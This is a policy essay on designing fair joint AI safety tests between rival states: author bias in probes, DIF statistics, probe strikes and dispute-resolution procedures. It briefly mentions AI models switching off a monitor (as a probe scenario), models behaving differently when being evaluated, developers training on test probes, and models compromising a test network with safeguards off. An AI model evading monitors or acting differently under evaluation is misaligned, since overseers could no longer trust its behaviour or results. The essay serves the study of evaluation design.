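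For the 2022 PISA test, two people translated each text independently and a third reconciled their versions, according to the OECD. Independent verifiers then compared each national version with the English or French source. An AI panel could use the same method for probes in Chinese and English. This would catch a mistranslated instruction, but it wouldn't correct a question that was already biased before translation, as the translated versions of MMLU show.

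PISA can let so many people read its questions because cheating brings little reward. The results don't affect the students' futures, and a government that leaked the questions would have to coach students in many schools to change the national average. An AI company would have to coach only one model, so it would be unsafe to let a national centre in the tested state read a whole probe bank in advance, even though PISA's centres routinely handle secure test material.

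A Chinese official might also notice that the lead contractors for PISA 2025 were Australian, British and American. If an AI treaty similarly left the test writing to professional contractors, choosing them could become as contentious as choosing the custodian.

### Combining the results of several author groups

A panel also needs a rule for turning failures into a verdict. Suppose three author groups supply 30 probes each, and a failure rate of 15 per cent or more breaches the treaty. A model fails 18 of group X's probes (60 per cent) but only 3 of the 60 from groups Y and Z (5 per cent). If the custodian pools all the probes, the model has failed 21 of 90, or 23 per cent, and is in breach. If a breach instead requires a failure rate of at least 15 per cent on each of two groups' probes, the model is not in breach.

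The two-group rule stops one group from producing a guilty verdict alone. Unlike pooling, it also guards against a group that writes very easy probes to protect its own country's models.

| Pattern of failures | Group X | Group Y | Group Z | Overall | Pooling | Two-group rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all on one group's probes | 18 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 23% | Breach | No breach |
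| None on one group's easy probes | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 13% | No breach | Breach |

If a model is equally likely to fail each group's probes, the choice of rule matters little. A model with a true failure rate of 20 per cent would be found in breach about 88 per cent of the time under pooling and 84 per cent under the two-group rule. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent would be wrongly found in breach about 6 per cent of the time under pooling and 8 per cent under the two-group rule.

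The two-group rule can fail to distinguish a real hazard from a rigged set of probes. Group X may have written unfair probes, but it may also be the only group with chemists who know enough about a dangerous process to test for it. In that case, the model could help people carry out the process and still pass. Statistical methods can show that the model did unusually badly on group X's probes, but can't by themselves establish why.

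The treaty could treat such a result as unresolved and require another round. Group X would describe the hazard in general terms, and groups Y and Z would each write 15 new probes about it. If the model failed about 18 of these 30, the hazard would almost certainly be real. If it failed one or two, group X would have to explain what was different about its own probes. The extra round only works if the other groups can learn enough to write good probes. If the knowledge is classified, they probably can't, and the dispute would have to go to whichever body hears complaints.

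The nationality of the groups matters as much as the rule. If X and Y were American and British, Beijing would object that two allies could find against a Chinese model by themselves. If the groups were American, Chinese and Singaporean, and the Chinese group wrote lenient probes, a finding against a Chinese model would require failures on both the American and the Singaporean probes. The Singaporean group would then often decide the result, and the United States and China would both have a strong reason to pressure its members.

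### Letting states strike probes

The tested state might accept a test more readily if it could strike some probes beforehand, but even a small number of strikes can remove every probe for a particular hazard. Suppose a bank holds 300 probes, and only 6 of them test for help with one dangerous chemical. If the state can strike 30, it can remove all 6. The bank would still contain 270 probes and look almost complete, but no test drawn from it could detect that hazard.

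State B also has to read the probes to know which to strike. If it reads all 300, its developer can train on the 270 that remain. If state B struck all 6 probes on the chemical, state A would also quickly guess which hazard worried it, because the chance of 30 random strikes removing all 6 is less than one in a million.

The panel could limit strikes for each hazard as well as in total. If state B could strike no more than a third of the probes on any hazard, at least 4 of the 6 would remain. The panel could also require another author group to replace each struck probe with a new one on the same hazard. Neither rule would stop the leak, because state B would still have to read the probes.

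Another safeguard is to require a reason for each strike, which others can check. In 2010 the Olympiad's leaders excluded two shortlisted problems because they weren't new. They dropped a third after a British observer, Joseph Myers, cited a published paper that contained the result, as Smith reports. An AI panel could remove a probe if it was already public, fell outside the treaty, had a wrong scoring rule or relied on broken software. It would reject any strike made without a reason. An unlimited veto would be worse than a fixed number of strikes, because two rivals with vetoes could between them remove every probe that either one's models might fail.

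### Three ways to review secret probes

States could give the tested side some control over the test's fairness without handing it the whole bank of probes. They could isolate its reviewers, let it approve templates instead of finished probes, or let it strike probes after the test.

| Method | What the tested state reads | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated reviewers | All the probes in one test | Objections come before anyone knows the result | Reviewers remember the probes when they leave |
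| Review of templates | The structure and scoring rules | The finished probes stay secret | Bias can enter when someone fills in the details |
| Strikes after the test | The probes the model failed | Fewer probes are exposed | The state objects only to results it dislikes |

Isolated reviewers would work much like Olympiad leaders. Once state B's developer had committed to a frozen model, the custodian would draw 100 probes, and reviewers from state B would read them in a guarded building without phones. The reviewers could object to a probe before the test ran, and they would stay in the building until it ended. The custodian would then retire all 100 probes, because the reviewers might remember them. This method would be expensive, but it would give state B the closest look at the probes. It would not suit probes that contain weapons knowledge.

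A template is a probe with some details left blank. A template might describe an employee in a certain job who asks a model to finish a certain task on a computer with a certain monitor, and fail the model if it switches the monitor off. If each of the three blanks has 20 possible entries, the template yields 8,000 probes. State B could check the scoring rule and a few examples without seeing the probes the custodian will use. The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have since left, similarly let a country inspect a foreign observation plane before its flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, as Bucknall and colleagues explain.

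State B's developer could train its model on a template's structure. A model that then passes all 8,000 versions may well have become safer in that kind of situation, but it may still switch off a monitor in a situation that no template covers. The secret entries could also reintroduce bias. For example, a template about "a disputed claim" is no longer neutral if someone fills the blank with Taiwan. The panel would need to agree on a list of the kinds of entry allowed in each blank, and a reviewer from a third country could check the finished probes against it.

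Strikes after the test would expose the fewest probes if state B saw only those its model had failed. If the model failed 20 of 100, each test would use up 20 probes instead of 100, and the bank would last five times as long. But if state B could strike probes without justification, the number it was allowed to strike could decide the verdict. If the limit were a 15 per cent failure rate, five strikes would leave 15 failures in 95 probes, or 15.8 per cent, which is still a breach. A sixth would leave 14 in 94, or 14.9 per cent, and the model would pass. State B should therefore have to persuade somebody else that each probe was unfair. Seeing the text of the 20 probes might also help its developer prepare for similar ones in the next test.

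A sensible panel would probably begin with templates, because they reveal the least and prevent many arguments about scoring. It could use isolated reviewers for a new subject, when nobody yet trusts the authors, and save strikes after the test for results close to the limit. For classified weapons probes, state B could at most review a template with the technical details removed. If it refused to accept a result on that basis, the panel would have to leave those probes out of the joint test.

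## Measuring whether a test is biased by its authors

Reviewers can overlook a slant in the probes they read, and people from the tested state may not be allowed to read the classified ones. The scores offer separate evidence of bias. If state Y's models do far worse on state X's probes than on anyone else's, the gap needs an explanation. A statistician can find such a pattern from a table of passes and failures without reading the probes.

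### Ability, difficulty and odds

The one-parameter model of test scores gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each probe a difficulty, δ. The chance of passing is σ(θ − δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. An AI model passes half the time when its ability equals the probe's difficulty, 73 per cent of the time when its ability is one point higher, and 27 per cent when it is one point lower. In a safety test a pass means safe behaviour, so "ability" means how reliably the model behaves safely. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks to produce its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

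The difference θ − δ is the logarithm of the odds of passing, or log-odds. A model that passes 80 of 100 equally difficult probes has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.39. Subtracting one model's log-odds from another's on the same probes cancels out the difficulty.

The formula assumes that a better model is more likely to succeed on every probe. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for each pairing of model and question, because some questions systematically suit some models. An author effect is a difference of this kind that depends on who wrote the probe.

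### How examiners find questions that favour one group

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes this from a plain difference in scores, which may only mean that one group is better at the subject.

Two American medical researchers, Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, published the most widely used check in 1959. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discusses its use on exam questions. The examiner sorts test-takers into bands by total score, compares the two groups within each band, and combines the comparisons into one odds ratio.

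Suppose 1,000 students from each of two countries take an exam, and 700 from the first country but only 400 from the second are high scorers. On one question, 65 per cent of the first country's students pass and 50 per cent of the second's. If 80 per cent of high scorers and 30 per cent of low scorers pass in both countries, the question treats equals equally, and the first country simply has more strong students. Now suppose that only 60 per cent of the second country's high scorers and 15 per cent of its low scorers pass. The combined odds ratio is

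(560 × 160/1,100 + 90 × 510/900) ÷ (140 × 240/1,100 + 210 × 90/900) ≈ 2.6.

In each band, the top line multiplies the first country's passes by the second's failures, and the bottom line does the reverse. A fair question would give about 1. *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, from the US education statistics agency NCES, describes the rules the agency uses for national school tests. A question gets the strongest flag if its odds ratio is above about 1.9 and chance is unlikely to explain most of the difference. This question would get that flag, but with 100 students per country instead of 1,000, the same percentages would get only a weaker one.

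PISA compares many countries at once. According to the OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*, the organisers first assume that each question is equally difficult everywhere. If that doesn't fit the answers from one country or language group, they usually give the question its own difficulty for that group, and rarely discard the answers. The question still helps to measure that group, but no longer helps to compare it with others. In 2022, the common difficulties fit 115 of 125 groups on more than 85 per cent of the mathematics questions. In reading, Viet Nam needed its own difficulty for 34 of 87 questions, too many for a strong link to the international scale.

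Copying PISA's remedy in a safety test would be dangerous. Suppose a probe finds that only Y's models help users make a certain chemical. PISA's method would treat the probe as unusually hard for Y's models and adjust their score to allow for it, so the score would no longer reflect a real hazard. When a probe is flagged, someone should therefore investigate it before anyone adjusts the score.

The Mantel-Haenszel check also misses bias that affects every probe equally. If X writes the whole test and slants it this way against Y's models, their total scores fall too, so the check would match them with weaker models and no single probe would stand out. The check needs many test-takers, too. OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) gives the required sample for most countries as 6,300 students, whereas an AI test may involve one model from each state. Comparing whole sets of probes by different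 authors avoids both problems.

### A worked example with two states

Suppose the author groups of X and Y each write 100 probes, and the custodian gives all 200 to one model from each state. The formula becomes σ(θ − δ + a), where the author effect a is the log-odds that a model gains or loses on one group's probes.

| | Passes on X's 100 probes | Passes on Y's 100 probes | Difference in log-odds |
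|---|---|---|---|
| X's model | 82 (log-odds 1.52) | 70 (0.85) | 0.67 |
| Y's model | 60 (0.41) | 80 (1.39) | −0.98 |

Without author effects, each difference in the last column would reflect only how much easier X's probes are than Y's, and the two differences would be equal apart from chance. Instead they are 1.65 apart, which means the odds of passing differ by a factor of about 5.

The standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of all eight counts (1/82 and 1/18 for the first result, and so on). It is 0.47 if the responses are independent. The gap is 3.5 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce one that big less than once in 2,000 tests.

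The responses may not be independent, though. If each group had written 20 templates and filled in each one five times, its 100 probes might give only about as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error would then be about 1.05, and chance would produce such a gap about 12 per cent of the time.

TIMSS's *The Test-Curriculum Matching Analysis* contains a real table of this sort from an international school test in 2011. Each country marked the questions that its own curriculum covered. Russian fourth-graders scored 65 per cent on Russia's selection and 63 per cent on the American one, while American pupils scored 56 per cent on Russia's selection and 62 per cent on their own. The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.34, a fifth of the gap in the example. Most countries gained only a point or two on their own selection, and the rankings hardly moved. But these countries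 were choosing from a test they had written together, and their selections overlapped heavily, so rival states writing separate probes could easily differ more.

### What the gap cannot settle

The gap of 1.65 combines four possible author effects, and the four scores can't separate them. The table shows what would follow if the whole gap came from just one effect.

| Distorted result | Possible cause | Passes without the distortion | Better model |
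|---|---|---|---|
| Y's model on X's probes | X's probes are unfair to it | 89 instead of 60 | Y's |
| Y's model on Y's probes | Y's probes are lenient to it, or its developer trained on them | 43 instead of 80 | X's |
| X's model on X's probes | X's probes are lenient to it, or its developer trained on them | 47 instead of 82 | Y's |
| X's model on Y's probes | Y's probes are unfair to it | 92 instead of 70 | X's |

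Both governments could accept the calculation and still claim to have the safer model.

There may also be no bias. If X's authors write mostly about hacking and Y's mostly about biology, a real difference in what the models are good at would produce the same gap. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), the closest AI study, found something like this. The researchers applied the Mantel-Haenszel check to HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. When they matched the models on a single overall score, 13 of 398 requests seemed to favour one company's models. When they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text, only one request was still flagged.

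Copyright may explain part of this, because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training. Two models can therefore have the same overall score but differ on copyright. Stewart and colleagues don't conclude that the companies' models are alike, since finer matching can also hide real differences. Two cybercrime requests were still flagged when the researchers matched models within seven types of harm.

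They also compared closed models with open ones. The closed models scored far higher on average (0.78 against 0.51), yet no request showed DIF between the two groups. So a government could not show that a test was unfair merely by pointing to its models' low scores.

Reading the flagged probes may not show why they were flagged, either. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models on 42,180 American school-test questions to predict DIF from the wording. Many of the words linked to DIF belonged to minor topics that the test was supposed to cover. The researchers suggest this may be why reviews of flagged questions are so often inconclusive.

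Language is another possible cause, if X's authors write in English and Y's in Chinese. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on translated benchmarks. In one benchmark, with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the order of difficulty was similar in German and Russian (a correlation of 0.72) but not in French and Telugu (0.19). Some problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across nearly the whole range. In a second benchmark, science questions were more stable than those on subjects such as business and the humanities. A custodian could run both states' probes in both languages. If the gap shrank when the models took all the probes in one language, translation would be a likely cause.

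### How far third countries narrow it down

Suppose authors in a third country, Z, also write 100 probes. X's model passes 77 of them and Y's model passes 85, so Y's model leads by 0.53 in log-odds, almost the same as its lead on Y's own probes (0.54). On X's probes, however, X's model leads by 1.11. The results on X's and Z's probes therefore differ by 1.64, with a standard error of about 0.49, so X's probes probably need investigating before Y's.

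The result may be less helpful. If X's model passes 78 of Z's probes and Y's passes 73, Z's set falls about halfway between the other two. It differs from each by about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.47, so chance could plausibly explain either difference.

Models from third countries can show which rival's model is behaving unusually. Suppose X's probes are harder than Y's by 0.98 for several of these models, just as they are for Y's model. Then Y's model is behaving normally, and the whole gap comes from X's model. Together with the first result from Z's probes, this would suggest that X's model does unusually well on X's probes, either because the probes are lenient to it or because its developer trained on them.

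X's authors could separate these two possibilities by writing fresh probes after the developer has committed to a frozen model. If the advantage disappears on the fresh probes, the developer probably trained on the old ones. If it remains, the developer may have trained on many imitations of the old ones, or the probes may suit the model for some other reason.

The pattern of answers could help too, since a model that passes X's hardest probes but fails easy ones elsewhere would look suspicious. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to public benchmarks. It analyzes answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and uses expected response patterns to detect models that behave differently when being evaluated.

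All of this depends on the third country being neutral, which the scores can't prove. If Z is X's ally and its authors share X's assumptions, Z's probes may agree with X's and make Y's look biased. Third-country models may also be adaptations of American or Chinese ones.

### Bias in the scorer

Even when the probes are fair, a biased scorer can produce an author effect, particularly if each state scores its own probes. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes an extension of the formula that includes the scorer's severity. In its simplest form, the chance of a pass becomes σ(θ − δ − s), where s is larger for a stricter scorer. The paper also cites two 2025 studies in which education researchers used this method to check the severity and consistency of AI scorers.

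A scorer who is equally strict with everyone doesn't favour either model, though strictness may push both over a treaty's limit on failures. The bias that matters between rivals is extra severity towards one side's model. To measure it, both sides' scorers have to mark the same answers. Suppose each model gives 100 answers. X's scorer passes 82 from X's model and 60 from Y's, while Y's scorer passes 85 and 75. The lead of X's model in log-odds is 1.11 with X's scorer and 0.64 with Y's, so about two-fifths of the larger lead depends on who did the scoring. This doesn't show which scorer is right, so reviewers would still have to read the answers on which the two disagree, but those would be far fewer than the full set.

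AI scorers have the same problem. The HarmBench scores that Stewart and colleagues used came from two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the researchers warn that any bias in the judges carries over into the results. GPT-4o was scoring OpenAI's own models in a comparison with a competitor's. Requiring a perfect score from both judges limited the effect of any bias, because GPT-4o could not pass an answer alone, although it could still fail one.

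An AI scorer may also be more lenient in one language than in another. On one set of probes in the institutes' second joint exercise, the automated scorer passed about half of the Japanese answers that human annotators found unacceptable. If Y's probes were in Japanese and X's in English, the scorer's leniency would look like leniency by Y's authors.

### The limits of few probes and few models

With 100 probes from each group and pass rates like those in the worked example, a custodian would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an author effect of 1.3. It would usually miss an effect of 0.8, half the size of the one in the example.

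| Gap in log-odds | Effect on the odds | Probes needed per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 11 times | 30 |
| 1.3 | 3.7 times | 100 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 times | About 250 |
| 0.34 (Russia and the US in TIMSS) | 1.4 times | About 1,500 |

Thirty probes per group may be enough to judge the model, but they would reveal only very large author effects. Safe models also make bias harder to detect. If both models pass 95 per cent of both sets, the standard error with 100 probes per group almost doubles, to 0.92. Stewart and colleagues had to leave out three other safety benchmarks because nearly every model passed nearly every item.

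Adding probes doesn't make up for testing too few models. The standard error of 0.47 measures how far two particular models could differ by chance. It can't show whether X's probes are unfair to Y's models in general or whether this one model has an odd weakness. Suppose models from the same country typically vary by about 0.5 in how much better they do on X's probes than on Y's. With one model per state, the standard error for a claim about the two countries' models in general rises to 0.85, and the gap of 1.65 is barely distinguishable from chance. Testing five independent models from each state would reduce the standard error to about 0.38. Five models from one company would reduce it less, because they share much of their training.

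Effects too small to detect can still decide a close result. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five public benchmarks and five model families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They kept only the half of each benchmark's questions on which results depended least on a model's family. The overall rankings barely changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47 per cent swapped places on four of the benchmarks. When questions were removed at random instead, the typical figure was 11 to 25 per cent. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and they stress that a large family effect doesn't mean a question is unfair. Under a treaty with a 15 per cent limit on failures, the choice of authors would matter little to a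 model that failed 40 per cent of the probes, but could easily decide the verdict on one that failed 14 or 16 per cent.

A custodian could gather more evidence by combining results from many tests and letting outside statisticians check them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results question by question. For secret probes, the custodian could withhold the text and publish a table with each probe's code number, author group, language and result for each model. Outsiders could also use this table to find broken probes. Under the one-parameter formula, models that pass one question should be more likely to pass any other, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds invalid questions by looking for ones that break this pattern. If the strongest models fail a probe and the weakest pass it, the scoring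 rule may be wrong.

The code numbers would have to change with every release and bear no relation to the order in which the authors submitted their probes. Otherwise X's authors could work out which of their own probes had got past the safeguards of Y's model. Even with new codes, they might recognise a probe that was much harder than the rest, so the custodian might have to show the full table only to statisticians whom both states had approved.

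## Settling disputes over unfair tests

Statistics can show that a model did unusually badly on one author group's probes, but someone still has to decide whether the result stands. Before a test, State B might object that the request falls outside the treaty. During the test, it might object that the set-up is faulty, and afterwards that the score is wrong or a probe was unfair. No single body could judge all of these complaints well. For example, few diplomats who can decide whether a treaty covers a request could also find a fault in a software log.

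No AI treaty has such rules. The table outlines how they might work, based on chemical, nuclear, sporting and commercial practice. The time limits are only suggestions.

| Complaint | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is outside the treaty | A council of member states | The request and the treaty's list of hazards | 3 days | The developer freezes the model, and the custodian prepares the test |
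| The set-up is faulty | An engineer whom both states accepted in advance | Settings, error counts and control probes | 2 days | The custodian pauses the test and releases no scores |
| The score is wrong | An umpire institute in a third country | The model's responses and the scoring rules | 10 days | The result is provisional |
| A probe is unfair | Three adjudicators from third countries | The probe, its scoring rule and other models' results | 30 days | The result is provisional |

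### Requests outside the treaty

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it because it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all the council's members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote.

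Under the 1996 *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council approve it within 96 hours of the request. The two states involved may speak but not vote. No state has used this procedure, because the treaty can't enter into force until certain states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't.

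| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not happen |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Obstruction by the accused state's friends | Very hard, since they need 31 votes | Easier, since 22 members can block it by voting no or abstaining |
| Harassment by the requesting state | Easier, since 11 members can save a bad request by not voting to stop it | Hard, since it needs 30 supporters |
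| Penalty for abuse | The requesting state may have to pay some of the costs | It may have to pay for the preparations, and may lose for a time its right to request inspections or to sit on the council |

If both states sit on the council, the 22 and the 11 each fall by two, because the two states can't vote.

The defaults matter most when many governments want to stay out of a dispute. In June 2025, 19 of the 35 members of the IAEA's board voted for the finding against Iran, 3 voted against and 11 abstained. If the vote had been on a request for an inspection, the test-ban rule, scaled down to 35 members, would have required 21 votes in favour, so the request would have failed. The chemical rule would have required 27 votes to stop the inspection, so it would have gone ahead. Governments might vote differently on an inspection than on a finding, but abstaining would probably still appeal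 to those that trade with both sides.

Once an inspection is under way, the test ban lets it continue by default. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and they carry on unless a majority of the whole council votes within 72 hours to stop them. But they need majority approval to drill or to stay longer than 60 days. An AI treaty could similarly require more support for more intrusive tests, though such rules would matter mainly for closed models. For example, a routine test of a closed model could go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objected, while a test with the model's safeguards off would need a majority in favour.

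The chemical treaty allows only 12 hours partly because a guilty state could use any delay to clean up the site. An AI council could take longer if the developer had to publish a commitment to the model's file as soon as it received notice of the request. Three days would give diplomats time to consult their governments. The custodian would prepare the test in the meantime, as both treaties require their own staff to do.

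The council would need a fixed list of hazards to judge requests against. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the drug-testing rules for international sport, keeps such a list for banned substances. Under its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), WADA must publish the list at least once a year and consult governments about changes, which normally take effect three months after publication. The Code also bars athletes from arguing in a hearing that a substance should not be on the list. Similarly, state B could object that a probe topic, such as a territorial dispute, is not on the treaty's list, but it could not contest whether hacking belongs there.

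Even requests within the treaty's scope can become harassment. If the custodian retires each probe after one use, a state that requested a 100-probe test every month would empty a bank of 1,000 in ten months. The treaty could let each state request two tests a year of another member's models under the chemical rule, and require a vote to approve any more.

The penalties for abuse should probably be mild, because a state that expects punishment whenever a test finds nothing may never request one. Losing the right to request tests for a year would be a better deterrent than paying for the test, which would hardly trouble the United States or China. Neither of the two treaties treats a request as abuse merely because the inspection finds nothing. Too few requests may be a bigger danger than too many. No member of the chemical treaty is known to have requested a challenge inspection since it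 took effect in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the Douma attack instead of firing missiles.

### Faults in the set-up

Testers sometimes discover their mistakes only later. In November 2026, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute had not deliberately included a way to break in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards off, this model and its predecessor compromised the network in every completed run.

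However, a configuration error had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold. The institute disclosed this itself and plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

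The mistake weakens the claim that the models can break in from outside, but not the claim that they can take over a well-defended network from a foothold. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, apparently with the same head start, so the extra access did not make the task easy. But if a Chinese institute had made the same mistake when testing an American model, Washington could have gone too far and called the whole result rigged.

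Anti-doping law offers one way to limit when such a fault can overturn a result. Under the 2027 Code, a hearing panel presumes that an accredited laboratory followed WADA's laboratory standard. To rebut this presumption, the athlete must show that the laboratory probably departed from the standard and that the departure could reasonably have caused the positive result. The anti-doping organisation must then prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the result. This standard of proof is higher than a balance of probability but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. An athlete cannot rely on a mistake that could not have affected the result, even if the mistake was serious.

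In the Zero Energy case, the institute has admitted the mistake, and the extra access could reasonably have helped the models. The institute would therefore have to prove that the access made no difference, most directly by rerunning the test from outside the network. Until then, the finding would cover only an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

This presumption is fair only if a written standard exists. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025) is 146 pages long, and WADA had amended it nine times before approving the version that takes effect in January 2027. AI testers have nothing comparable, so state B would struggle to show that a tester had broken the rules. The custodian would first have to write down the model's settings, its starting access, the number of attempts and how interrupted runs are treated. For example, a computer fault cut short one of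 GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy, and the institute reported 11 successes in 11 completed runs. Leaving out the interrupted run seems reasonable, but a tester free to decide afterwards which runs count could also leave out runs whose results it dislikes.

State B would also need evidence, but full logs would expose the probes. The custodian could instead give it the settings, the error counts, the number of times the model used each tool, and the results of the control probes. In the Japanese test of GLM-5.3, the model never called the scoring tool on 32 of 41 flaws. Z.ai would have known from that figure that something was wrong, without learning anything about the flaws.

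An engineer whom both states had accepted in advance could rule on these complaints within two days. The engineer should rule before seeing the scores, so that nobody can suspect that the scores influenced the ruling. If the engineer found a fault, the custodian would repeat the affected part of the test with unused probes. State B should have to raise a fault as soon as it sees the evidence. Otherwise, it could wait for the result and complain only if the result was bad.

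### Second samples

In sport, an athlete who gives a urine sample pours it into two bottles and seals them while an official watches. The laboratory analyses the first, the A sample, and stores the second, the B sample. If the A sample contains a banned substance, the athlete can ask the laboratory to analyse the B sample, and can attend its opening or send a representative. If the B sample does not confirm the result, the finding is normally dropped.

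WADA treats notice of the opening as an important protection. If an anti-doping organisation failed to give proper notice, and this failure could reasonably have caused the finding, the organisation must prove that the failure did not cause it. It can do so by showing that an independent witness observed the opening and analysis and saw nothing irregular. The athlete therefore can't invalidate the result by staying away.

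The same laboratory usually analyses both bottles. The B sample can expose a mix-up or contamination, but it offers less protection against a biased laboratory or a faulty method. A dispute between rival states would also need a second laboratory.

### The umpire assay

Buyers and sellers of metal ores have a routine for settling disputes over measurement. When a mine sells copper concentrate to a smelter, the price depends on the concentrate's copper content. Each side's laboratory analyses samples from the same shipment, and both sides keep sealed samples in reserve. They exchange results at the same time, so neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's. If the results differ by no more than an agreed tolerance, the two sides take the average. Otherwise, an independent laboratory, called the umpire, analyses a reserve sample.

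Suppose both states score the same 100 responses from state B's model. State A finds 12 per cent unsafe and state B finds 5 per cent. The 7-point gap exceeds the 3 percentage points they had agreed to tolerate, so the responses go to an institute in a third country, which finds 10 per cent unsafe.

Under some contracts, the umpire's figure is final if it lies between the other two, which would settle the dispute at 10 per cent. Others average the umpire's figure with the nearer of the two, which here would give 11 per cent. If the treaty allowed failure rates of up to 10 per cent, the model would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so the states have to choose the rule in advance. The side whose figure is further from the umpire's commonly pays the fee. State B was 5 points away and state A was 2, so state B would pay.

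The averaging rule also discourages exaggeration. If state A had reported 20 per cent instead of 12, the umpire's 10 per cent would have been closer to state B's figure, so the final result would have been 7.5 per cent instead of 11, and state A would have paid the fee. Exaggerating within the tolerance is safer for a state. If both states honestly found 10 per cent but state A reported 13, the average would be 11.5 per cent and no umpire would check it. The treaty should therefore require an umpire for any result close to the limit, even if the two states nearly agree.

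A tolerance of 3 points is reasonable when both sides score the same responses, but too narrow if each side runs its own test on a different set of 100 probes. With a true failure rate of 10 per cent, two such tests would differ by more than 3 points about 40 per cent of the time by chance. To bring this down to about 5 per cent, each side would need nearly 800 probes.

The umpire should score all 100 responses without knowing how either state scored them. If it received only the disputed responses, it would know that the states disagreed about them and could not catch mistakes that both states had made. Even an honest umpire can't correct a biased scoring rule, though.

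### A reserved half of the probe bank

A custodian could apply both procedures by keeping half of its probe bank in reserve. Software would randomly split a bank of 1,000 probes into two halves with the same mix of hazards, languages and author groups. The custodian would publish a commitment to each half and draw the first test from one of them. The institute that ran this test would never have access to the other half.

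If state B disputed the result, the custodian would draw 100 probes from the reserve and run them on the same frozen model. An umpire institute would carry out and score the test. State B could send a witness to check that the reserve matched its published commitment and that the agreed program was running, but the witness would not read any probes. If state B sent nobody, an independent witness would attend.

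Suppose the model failed 20 of the first 100 probes but only 6 of the reserve. Chance would produce a difference that large well under 1 per cent of the time, so one of the tests was probably selected, set up or scored wrongly. If the model failed 20 and then 18, such a fault would be much less likely.

The treaty could require the second test to confirm the first, as in sport. If the limit were 15 failures in 100, a model with a true failure rate of 12 per cent would reach it about 22 per cent of the time in one test, but only about 5 per cent of the time in both. But more unsafe models would pass. A model with a true failure rate of 20 per cent would reach the limit about 92 per cent of the time in one test and about 85 per cent of the time in both.

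Testing with the reserved half of the bank can't reveal biased authorship, because the same people wrote both halves. If a tenth of the probes are slanted, each half will contain about that share, and the second test will repeat the first one's bias. Someone has to read the probes to settle a complaint about biased authorship.

### Who rules on an unfair probe

State B is unlikely to accept an adjudicator whom state A chose. In American labour disputes, an employer and a union often receive a list of seven arbitrators and take turns striking names until one is left. If the seven ranged from most favourable to state A to most favourable to state B, each state would strike the three it liked least, leaving the one in the middle, whichever state went first. States can strike adjudicators more safely than probes, because they don't need to learn any secrets to strike a name.

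However, alternate strikes can't correct a lopsided list. If five of the seven candidates came from American allies, the last one left would be one of them. All members could instead approve in advance a list of people from countries allied to neither rival. The two states would stop striking when three names remained, so that two panelists could outvote one poor choice. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from inspection teams, and the same rule would suit adjudicators who have to read secret probes.

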